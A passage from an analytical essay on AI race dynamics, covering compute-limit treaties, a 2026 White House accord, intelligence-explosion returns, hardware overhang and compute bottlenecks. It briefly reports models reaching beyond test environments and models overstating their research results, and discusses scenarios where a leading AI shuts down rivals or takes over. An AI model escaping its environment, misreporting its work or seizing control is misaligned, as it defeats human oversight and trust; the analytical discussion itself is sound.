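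These two limits fit together. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in theory, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. Sixteen of them would take about five years to reach the limit on training, whereas a thousand would take a month. A country could therefore overlook many small clusters without missing a forbidden project, provided nobody linked the clusters together.

Inspectors who found the chips would still need to determine their use, because a data centre that answers customers' questions looks much like one that is training a new model. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record a fingerprint of the model they were working on, and that their owner keep a full record of the training. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the computation to check whether the record was true. They would also need to track chips from the factory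 onwards, since an unregistered chip would leave no record to check.

Monitoring chips would make verification easier for some years, but better training methods could undermine it. If the computing needed for a given level of ability fell to a third every year, a model that once took a thousand chips a month to train would need only about 12 chips for the same time after four years, fewer than the monitoring threshold. The limits would have to keep falling until they covered ordinary computers, or the agreement would have to slow the discovery of better methods. Scher and colleagues choose to restrict research as well as training. Inspectors would then have to know what scientists were working on, which is the intrusive monitoring that Shulman and Armstrong had described.

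*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its computing limits without permission from a new international agency is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would only have to measure the computing, not prove what the developer intended. The drawback is that the same presumption would apply to a secret weapons laboratory and to a hospital consortium whose model for designing drugs exceeded the limits.

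Governments are far from signing such a treaty. In May 2026 President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, in areas that included biological, nuclear and cyber risks. The quote comes from *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an enthusiastic article on an advocacy group's website, and even that article reports only that the two leaders discussed the possibility of cooperating.

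### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with executives of six American companies: Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and Anthropic. The companies' commitments under it are voluntary. Despite its title, the accord has little to do with superintelligence as Bostrom or MIRI use the word. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

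webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the signed text at length. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models are to set up "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models do not break into computer systems.
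2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements for now. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump planned to name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten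 people.

The outside audits could be useful, because an auditor might find weaknesses that a company's own staff had missed or preferred to ignore. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment. But none of the four layers limits how large a model a company may train or how fast it may proceed. The Accord also has no foreign signatories, so Beijing neither receives nor makes any promise under it that inspectors could verify. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for slower development, signed it but described it as only "a start".

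Antitrust law, which is meant to keep competitors from making agreements that harm their customers, would be an obstacle for companies that wanted to slow down together, but not for states. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. Common safety standards are probably easier to defend in court than a joint promise to delay new models, but they would not relieve the pressure to cut corners as a delay would.

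## Whether intelligence reinvested in itself widens a lead

Whether a leader keeps pulling away after its rival's own intelligence explosion depends on how much further an AI can improve itself by using the intelligence it has gained. Yudkowsky called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI might use its gains to find better algorithms, design faster chips or get more computers. "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky's 40,000-word report of 2013, set out the question, and he hoped it would draw economists into answering it.

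### The multiplication factor

Yudkowsky borrowed his central number, the multiplication factor *k*, from nuclear physics. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. *k* is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round. After ten rounds, a thousand neutrons become about 350 if *k* is 0.9 and about 2,600 if *k* is 1.1.

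The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, reached a *k* of 1.0006. Its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. The growth was that slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946, too low for the reaction to grow. If the "prompt" neutrons, which appear at once, had given a *k* of 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds instead of 28 minutes.

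Yudkowsky used the example of a nuclear reactor to separate two questions that also matter for an AI: whether each round of improvement leads to a larger one, and how long a round takes. He did not claim that minds behave like uranium. He sketched three cases.

In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Each equal step in performance takes many times more computing than the last, so an AI that puts *w* units of work into improving itself gains only the logarithm of *w*. A million units return about 14, and adding those 14 to the next million raises the next return by about one part in a million. People might build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it wasn't worth the money, because the easy discoveries had already been made and a million von Neumanns achieved little more than one.

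In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, *k* is slightly above 1, as it is for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. No single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science. Growth speeds up gradually and everywhere, and people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

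In the "intelligence explosion", *k* is far above 1 and the rounds are short. The AI rewrites its own code, or rents or steals time on existing servers, so it never has to wait for a new chip factory. By the time those gains run out, it is intelligent enough to predict how proteins fold. It orders custom proteins from commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses them to build molecular machinery and then much faster computers. DeepMind's AlphaFold had largely solved protein structure prediction by 2020, but the rest of this sequence did not follow, so the later steps are probably harder than the scenario suggests.

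The length of a round of reinvestment matters because gains compound. An investment that returns 0.1 percent an hour, reinvested every hour, grows about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold over the same year. An AI trying to improve fast would therefore prefer quick changes to its code, for as long as it could find them.

### What the fossil record shows

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. Natural selection is a very inefficient way to improve a design, since it can only keep helpful random mutations. A mutation that makes its bearers 3 percent fitter has about a 6 percent chance of spreading through a species, and in a population of 100,000 it needs about 768 generations to do so. Even so, this process turned *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a small brain, into *Homo erectus* in about 3.2 million years, and *Homo erectus*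 into modern humans in another 1.8 million. If brains had become much harder to improve as they got better, the second step should have taken far longer than the first.

Brain size supports the same conclusion. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so a mutation that let it do the same work with less tissue would have saved a lot of food. If extra thinking had been worth little, selection would have favored smaller brains. Instead, brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting.

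Yudkowsky also thought that strongly diminishing returns would have left several species close together in intelligence. While our ancestors struggled with a difficult step, such as the move from simple signals to grammar, chimpanzees should have had time to catch up on the easier ones. Millions of species are poisonous, by comparison, and none is far ahead of the others.

Yudkowsky argued that natural selection put roughly constant pressure on the hominid brain from outside, whereas a self-improving AI would supply its own pressure, which would increase as it became smarter. If constant pressure produced steady gains in hominids, increasing pressure should produce accelerating gains in an AI. He expected an AI either to get stuck early, because it was too weak to find useful improvements, or to begin improving very quickly, with few systems spending long in between.

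He conceded several weak points:

- Time is a poor measure of effort. Hominids probably competed with one another more and more through their brains, so the last two million years may contain much more selection for intelligence than the earlier period. Yudkowsky replied that the human brain still looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain rather than a new organ. But he accepted that stronger selection could explain the apparent acceleration, which would leave returns that were merely steady.
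- If everyone wanted the cleverest mate, tiny differences in intelligence could have brought large rewards in offspring. An AI working on a technical problem gets no such bonus for being slightly better.
- Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, so the benefits of size may have levelled off recently.
- Engineers may struggle where evolution did not. Yudkowsky thought the reverse much more common, as with the wheel, which evolution has hardly ever produced.
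- Only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone to study its history, however unlikely that history was. He thought this might hide a very improbable step before the first mice, but that the few million years from ape to human were too short to contain one.

A larger difficulty is that the record stops at the human level. At most, it shows that brains did not become much harder to improve on the way to that level, and an intelligence explosion requires the same to hold far above it. Yudkowsky argued that there is no reason to expect a sudden barrier at that point, and that humans, who can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, are unlikely to be near the best possible design. That is a fair reason to expect some room for improvement, but it gives very little idea of how difficult further improvement would be.

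### What a week's lead is worth

Yudkowsky thought that returns on reinvestment would largely determine whether the takeoff was local (inside one project) or global (spread over many). In his most extreme local case, there are only a few leading projects, they keep their work secret, and their designs differ too much for one to use another's improvements. The leader's abilities rise sharply near the end. A competitor that was seven days behind then faces "a technological gulf", and the leading AI can shut it down or restrict its growth, resulting in a singleton.

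Yudkowsky went further and argued that high enough returns produce one winner almost regardless of the other conditions. He gave an extreme example, which he did not find plausible, in which a simple trick gives its finder superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology five seconds later. The finder would have no reason to sell the trick. If a rival is equally likely to find it at any moment in the following year, the chance of it doing so within those five seconds is about one in six million. If the leader needed six months to exploit the trick, the rival's chance of finding it in time would be one in two. Yudkowsky allowed for one exception, that very large minds might inevitably split into quarrelling parts.

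A made-up example shows when a week's lead turns into a gulf. Take two identical projects, one of which starts a week after the other. Each has a capability *x* that grows according to the rule

d*x*/d*t* = *x*^*a*

where the exponent *a* sets how strongly capability feeds back into growth. When *a* is 1, a project twice as capable improves twice as fast. When *a* is 2, it improves four times as fast. The unit of time can be chosen separately for each case.

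| Exponent *a* | How each project grows | Leader's capability divided by the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Ever more slowly in percentage terms, starting from almost nothing | 4 after two weeks, 1.23 after ten weeks, 1.04 after a year |
| 1 | Doubles every week | Always 2 |
| 2 | Faster and faster, becoming infinite on a definite date | 1.2 a month before the leader's date, 8 a day before, 169 an hour before |

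The last row uses *a* = 2, which makes a project's capability inversely proportional to the time left before its growth becomes infinite. When the leader has one day left, the follower has eight, so the leader is eight times as capable. When the leader has one hour left, the follower has 169 hours, so the leader is 169 times as capable.

A small lead therefore grows without limit relative to the rival's strength only if returns are increasing (*a* is greater than 1). A constant ratio can still be large. If both projects doubled every day instead of every week, a project with a seven-day lead would be 128 times as strong as its rival. But the ratio would stay at 128, and the rival would always reach the leader's present level a week later.

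Because nothing real grows to infinity, the leader would eventually reach some physical limit. An identical follower would reach the same limit a week later, and the lead would vanish. To stay ahead, the leader would have to use its advantage during that week to stop the follower. Yudkowsky's scenario assumes it can do so with technology it has only just invented.

The fossil record supports less than this scenario requires. If steady effort brings steady gains, and an AI's effort is proportional to its intelligence, then *a* is exactly 1 and a lead stays proportionally the same. Yudkowsky was left with this reading after his concession about stronger selection. For the lead to widen, he needed either returns that improve along the way or an AI whose research effort rises faster than its intelligence because it also thinks faster and runs on more machines, and he expected both.

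Yudkowsky described a "fully naive" argument from Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. If human researchers double the speed of computers in 18 months, researchers who run on those computers would need 18 months for the first doubling, nine for the second and four and a half for the third. They would reach infinite speed after 36 months. This is growth with *a* = 2. Yudkowsky did not trust these figures, but he thought faster researchers would beat the old trend by a wide margin.

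### Good ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such growth assumptions have almost nothing to support them. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. Accelerating trends often flatten. For example, a well-known model from 1960 closely fitted the growth of the world's population, yet it predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026.

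Thorstad gives examples of research getting harder. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the chip industry raised its research effort 18-fold. Self-improvement could also stall at a single bottleneck, just as factories and trials could hold up new weapons.

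Thorstad criticises two arguments other than Yudkowsky's. Chalmers had argued that Alan Turing was only a slightly better designer than most people but produced an enormously better machine, and inferred that greater intelligence brings at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligence. Thorstad replies that one favourable point can't establish the shape of a whole curve. Bostrom's model in "Superintelligence" is equivalent to *a* = 2. He based its figures on Moore's law and assumed that research effort had stayed roughly constant, but the 18-fold rise in effort contradicts that assumption. The objection to Chalmers also applies to the hominid argument, though less severely, because millions of years of evolution cover more of the curve than Turing's case does.

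The best reply to the objection that ideas get harder to find is that progress can still speed up if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, after which the same hardware can run two such researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and in theory growth becomes infinite after eight months.

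Forethought expresses this as *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Growth accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. In the made-up example, if the AI's research effort is proportional to its software level, then *a* = 2 − 1/*r*, so an *r* of 1 gives *a* = 1 and an *r* of 2 gives *a* = 1.5.

Applied to chips, the same measure makes Thorstad's evidence support the opposite conclusion. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of the transistor count, and Forethought reports a similar figure for the graphics chips used in AI. Research on chips became much harder, but if chips had been able to do that research, the supply of researchers would have grown faster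 than the difficulty.

Thorstad has another objection, which this calculation doesn't address. Computers have about 33 million times as many transistors as they did 50 years ago, but few people would call them 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponentially more computing has brought only linear gains in performance. The choice of scale partly explains this, because chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by about ten. Forethought counts research output instead of measuring intelligence, so doubling efficiency means twice as many researchers on the same machines. Yudkowsky would have considered more researchers the least valuable use of the gain, because he expected more from larger or faster minds, and most from better-designed ones.

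### Estimates of *r*

The figures for AI software are much less certain than those for chips. Forethought estimated in March 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. For image-recognition programs, the central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimate was 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard class of logic problems. After allowing for new abilities as well as efficiency, Forethought put *r* for AI software at about 1 to 4.

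Researchers made all those gains while their computing power was growing every year, and some of the progress may have come from the larger experiments this allowed. Forethought cut its estimate to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where hardware is held fixed. In the example, *a* could then be anything from 0 to 1.5, so a lead could either fade or explode.

Suppose a fully automated project doubles the quality of its software in the first month, and an identical rival starts a month later. If *r* is 0.7, the leader's software improves about 30-fold in ten months, but its advantage over the rival's falls from a factor of 2 to about 1.2. If *r* is 3, the leader makes the same improvement in about ten weeks, and its software is then about ten times as good as the rival's.

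Training time could reduce the effect of even a high *r*. The largest models take months to train. If each new generation needs a two-month training run, a rival seven days behind gets each generation a week later, and most of the time the two have models of the same generation. Forethought expects developers to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain to use on a larger model. Training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, but a lead of days would matter little until training runs also took only days.

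Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, think both sides of this debate rely on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. They would rather see experiments than further arguments from past trends.

### How much AI research AI can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. A steady doubling time corresponds to *a* = 1. On this trend, a developer a week ahead of its rival can automate tasks about 4.5 percent longer than its rival can, and a developer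 three months ahead can automate tasks about 1.8 times as long. But the trend also reflects rising spending on chips and staff, so it can't show how much of the growth comes from AI improving AI.

AI progress is weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study next requires the same sort of judgment.

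Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its research, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that it thinks its methods are valuable in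 a race.

Doubling the pace of AI research is still far from a runaway acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort yields better models. METR's assessment persuaded him that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but made him only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. Research has already doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but Davidson had always thought a shortage was more likely to come later.

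*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether recent models could come up with a new idea themselves. The models had to find a method that worked as well as a training technique invented by humans, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They had never seen the paper that introduced the technique, and they could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. The test covered only one technique, which is a small sample. Newer models that already knew of the method did better, but their results are weaker evidence that they can invent.

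*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and cautions that most tests of automated research cover narrow tasks whose success is easy to check. These results are compatible with METR's. AI can double a laboratory's pace by writing its code and running its experiments while people still choose the direction. But as long as people must supply the new ideas, they limit how fast the whole process can go, as the delayed neutrons did in Fermi's reactor.

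## Whether spare computing power makes the first success sudden

Computers keep getting cheaper while researchers look for a missing idea needed to build advanced AI. At a conference in Munich in October 2010, Shulman and Sandberg argued that the length of this search would determine how suddenly an intelligence explosion began.

They started from a forecast that the roboticist Hans Moravec and others had based on hardware trends. Sandberg's blog post about the talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, gives it in three steps:

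1. Processors as powerful as a human brain will be cheap by, say, 2040.
2. Human-level AI will follow within 30 years.
3. Human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion, which should therefore happen by 2070.

Critics, including Chalmers, usually attacked the second step, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if either side was right.

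If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI appears about when somebody can afford a computer big enough to run it. The project spends its whole budget on running one system, so it must wait for cheaper hardware before it can run a second copy or speed up the first. The intelligence explosion therefore at first proceeds no faster than Moore's law.

If software is the obstacle to human-level AI, hardware passes the level needed to run it and keeps improving while researchers are still stuck. Once somebody finds the right method, the surplus computing power, called a hardware overhang, can run many copies of the AI at once or a few very fast ones. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early intelligence explosion would be gradual and a late one sharp. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and gradual.

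To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the price of computing halves every 18 months and a project can afford exactly one human-level AI when hardware first becomes good enough.

| Wait for the software | Copies the same budget runs on the first day |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 3 years | 4 |
| 7.5 years | 32 |
| 15 years | About 1,000 |
| 30 years | About 1 million |

A project that had the software from the start would need 15 years to reach 1,000 copies on the same budget. But this assumes that the AI can't reduce the computing power it needs. If it first halves that requirement, the project can run a second copy without buying more hardware, and even an early explosion could be quick.

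A late explosion could also be smooth. Hardware might stop getting cheaper soon after it reached the human level, leaving no surplus. Or weaker AI systems might be profitable enough to use up the spare machines before a human-level system arrived.

### What faster computers had done for AI

Much of the talk dealt with whether better hardware improves AI. In many fields the link was weak, but Sandberg reported gains in chess, text processing and computer vision. Cheap computers had also let researchers use larger datasets and had drawn clever people into computer science. But better software often brought bigger improvements. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

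This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because a billionfold gain in hardware only helps programs that use it. The University of Toronto network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 trained on two graphics cards made for video games, and its basic method was decades old. Researchers in 2010 probably already had an overhang of unused computing power, and the modest results of the previous 40 years showed little about what the new machines could do.

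Sandberg blamed a serial bottleneck, meaning steps that people must take one after another. New algorithms need rare insights, and researchers must often wait for one experiment to finish before designing the next. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten, although the total hours would be the same.

The bottleneck makes an overhang more likely but less useful. If extra researchers add so little, 1,000 copies of an AI researcher would also add little. The project would do better to run one copy 1,000 times faster. That copy could do ten years of thinking in less than four days, though it would still have to wait for its experiments.

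Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a similar objection. Useful research effort is limited by the supply of researchers or by the tools for dividing up their work and combining the results, whichever is scarcer. Researchers have usually been scarcer. Automation could reverse that, leaving a laboratory with more AI workers than it can organise.

### A winner nobody expected

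A sudden success makes a race more dangerous. If the leader is six months ahead of its rival and runs one copy of its AI, it gets half a year of work from the AI before the rival succeeds. If it runs 1,000 copies, it gets 500 years of work, some of which it could use to stay ahead. Sandberg warned that most societies would be unprepared, that there would be little time to make the AIs "docile", and that strong first-mover advantages would tempt developers to compromise on safety.

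That temptation depends on what the teams know. If a breakthrough surprises even the team that makes it, the prospect of it can't have made them hurry beforehand. They would feel the pressure afterwards, once they had a working system and idle computers, because every week they spent testing would give a rival another week to find the same idea.

Shulman and Sandberg concluded from this that if AI seems to be making little progress despite better computers, that is a reason to prepare, since it suggests that an overhang is growing. Sandberg suggested making researchers aware of the risk, creating incentives to limit arms races, and perhaps even slowing Moore's law on purpose. But he noted that few groups would anticipate the breakthrough, so few would pay to keep up protections against it, and he asked who would want to slow down Moore's law.

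Another option was to remove the software obstacles early, while computing was still expensive. Sandberg presumed this would be very hard, because otherwise somebody would already have done it. This option also conflicts with any attempt to slow a race, because it requires speeding up AI research as a safety measure. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a version of this argument in 2023, when he wrote that a shorter wait for AGI would probably mean a slower takeoff because less computing power would have built up.

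Sandberg called the argument "pretty general" and perhaps not very deep, and said the first step was to check it. He also considered limits other than hardware and software. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* quotes a list of his that also includes investment, economic growth and the time it takes to gather information by experiment.

### Brain emulation

Sandberg also suggested speeding up work on brain emulation so that it would arrive while computers could only just run it. An emulation needs a detailed scan, a good model of how brain cells behave, and enough computing power. The size of the jump when emulation first works depends on which of these comes last.

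If computing power is the last requirement for brain emulation to be met, several groups may already have usable scans and be waiting for the price of computing to fall. They can roughly predict when it will fall far enough, and the first emulation will be slow or very expensive. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, the first group to succeed might run thousands of copies of one person within days, while its rivals have none. Sandberg acknowledged that faster work on scanning might therefore not help, because researchers could get stuck on the neuroscience while spare computing power built up anyway.

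Sandberg thought that brain emulations would be easier than AI to keep friendly. They might also reveal how thinking works and so lead to ordinary AI. He considered that relatively good news, provided it happened early enough for limited hardware to hold the AI back. But nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and AI has advanced anyway.

### How developers used up the surplus

The Toronto network of 2012 needed roughly 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations to train. A training run of 10^26 operations is about 200 million times larger. Most of that growth came from companies buying far more chips and running them for longer, and only a small part came from cheaper chips. There was an overhang, but developers used it up over more than a decade, as each better model attracted the money for a larger one. This was much more gradual than what Shulman and Sandberg had pictured, which was a single breakthrough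 that could run on a stock of idle machines.

The new methods also helped less on small machines. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but that figure is very uncertain because the older networks in the experiments never got beyond 10^17. Even in the measured range, waiting for an idea can't be neatly separated from waiting for hardware, because more hardware made the idea more useful.

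Software has recently improved very fast. The same Epoch AI article gives its author's best guess that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with a likely range from twofold to fiftyfold. Much of this may come from better training data. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. He still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

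Some of Kaplan's figures suggest another kind of surplus, untapped ability in the models themselves. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Better training can thus bring out abilities that a model equally good at predicting text lacked, although reinforcement learning also takes computing power.

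### Training costs more than running

The 2010 argument left out training. Shulman and Sandberg assumed that a hardware-limited project would need its whole computer to run the first human-level AI. Training one of today's models takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so a developer that has just finished a large training run has enough chips to run a great many copies.

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each fragment of text, and running it takes about two. If training a model with a trillion parameters took 10^26 operations over three months, the same amount of computing would let it write about 50 trillion fragments. If each copy wrote 50 fragments a second around the clock, the developer's chips could run about 125,000 copies at once. Chips usually work less efficiently when running a model than when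 training it, but even at a tenth of the efficiency they could run more than 12,000 copies.

Forethought likewise expects that soon after AI can do all AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. An early success could therefore come with an overhang. This is the biggest correction to Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion. Their 2010 model fits brain emulation better, because an emulated adult needs no training run.

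These chips would seldom be idle, however. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines an overhang as hardware that developers can divert to powerful AI once the software exists. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Diverting hardware now therefore means turning away paying customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and other companies controlled the rest.

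### A thousand researchers and no new chips

Even with thousands of copies of its AI, a project might run short of computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought's Tom Davidson called this the best objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) treat research as the output of two inputs, thinking and computing. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, cleverer researchers can make up for scarce computing by choosing better experiments. If σ is below 1, computing eventually limits what they can do, no matter how many of them there are.

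Suppose thinking and computing have equal weight in their formula, and the amount of thinking grows 1,000-fold while computing stays fixed.

| σ | Growth in effective research |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2.58 | 330-fold |

If σ is 0.5, even an infinite number of copies would only double the research. An explosion would then require software improvements to get easier to find as software got better, so that progress would accelerate even with a fixed human staff. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible.

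Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the staff and computing that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that the estimate was 2.58. But the newest models grew so quickly that an experiment close to their size became more expensive, even as each operation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing, the estimate was about zero.

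The two results support opposite conclusions about an explosion, and the data are too poor to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. It may be more useful to ask how much an AI researcher can learn from small experiments. If it could reliably predict from a small test how a method would work in a huge model, computing power would be much less of a bottleneck.

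Methods that work best at large scale make this harder, and they are another reason to lower estimates of returns based on years of growing training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the correction is small, since companies probably compare models only months apart. In his hypothetical example, the measured gain in efficiency over a year falls from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. This would lower the estimated returns on reinvestment by roughly a quarter, which could still matter because existing estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for a software intelligence explosion.

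Running more copies of an AI also doesn't help with a task that none of them can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes software improvements that get more AI research out of each chip from those that shrink the share of tasks only people can do. If the tasks depend on one another, the ones only people can do limit the whole project until AI becomes more capable.

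If computing power limits an intelligence explosion, governments or companies could use that limit to slow one down. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a modern counterpart to slowing Moore's law. AI companies would let an auditor check how they used their chips, and would move most of the chips from research on more capable models to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on research into more capable models from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover without further measures.

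This plan keeps all existing chips in place, while slowing Moore's law would have left the world with fewer. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts out using 64 percent of its computing for capabilities research. If it cut that to 15 percent and later broke the agreement, it could more than quadruple its computing for capabilities research as soon as it switched the chips back.

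## Whether rivals can copy the leader and catch up

Fast self-improvement gives a project a lasting lead only if its rivals can't get hold of the improvements. Hanson thought they nearly always could. In November 2008 he opened the blog debate collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky with an imaginary company called UberTool and asked his readers to judge it as a venture capitalist would.

UberTool has found a set of tools useful for improving one another, and plans to spend millions on improving them round after round. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements for its own toolmakers. Once its costs are low enough, it will suddenly enter most of the world's industries and dominate them. Hanson agreed that tools sometimes improve one another very fast, but said that these bursts usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had substantially changed the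 growth rate of the world economy. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need an invention as important as the first animal brains or human brains, and that one as important as farming would not be enough. He also said he would distrust the company if it talked about return on investment, because people who really expected to take over the world wouldn't talk like that.

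### Engelbart's tools

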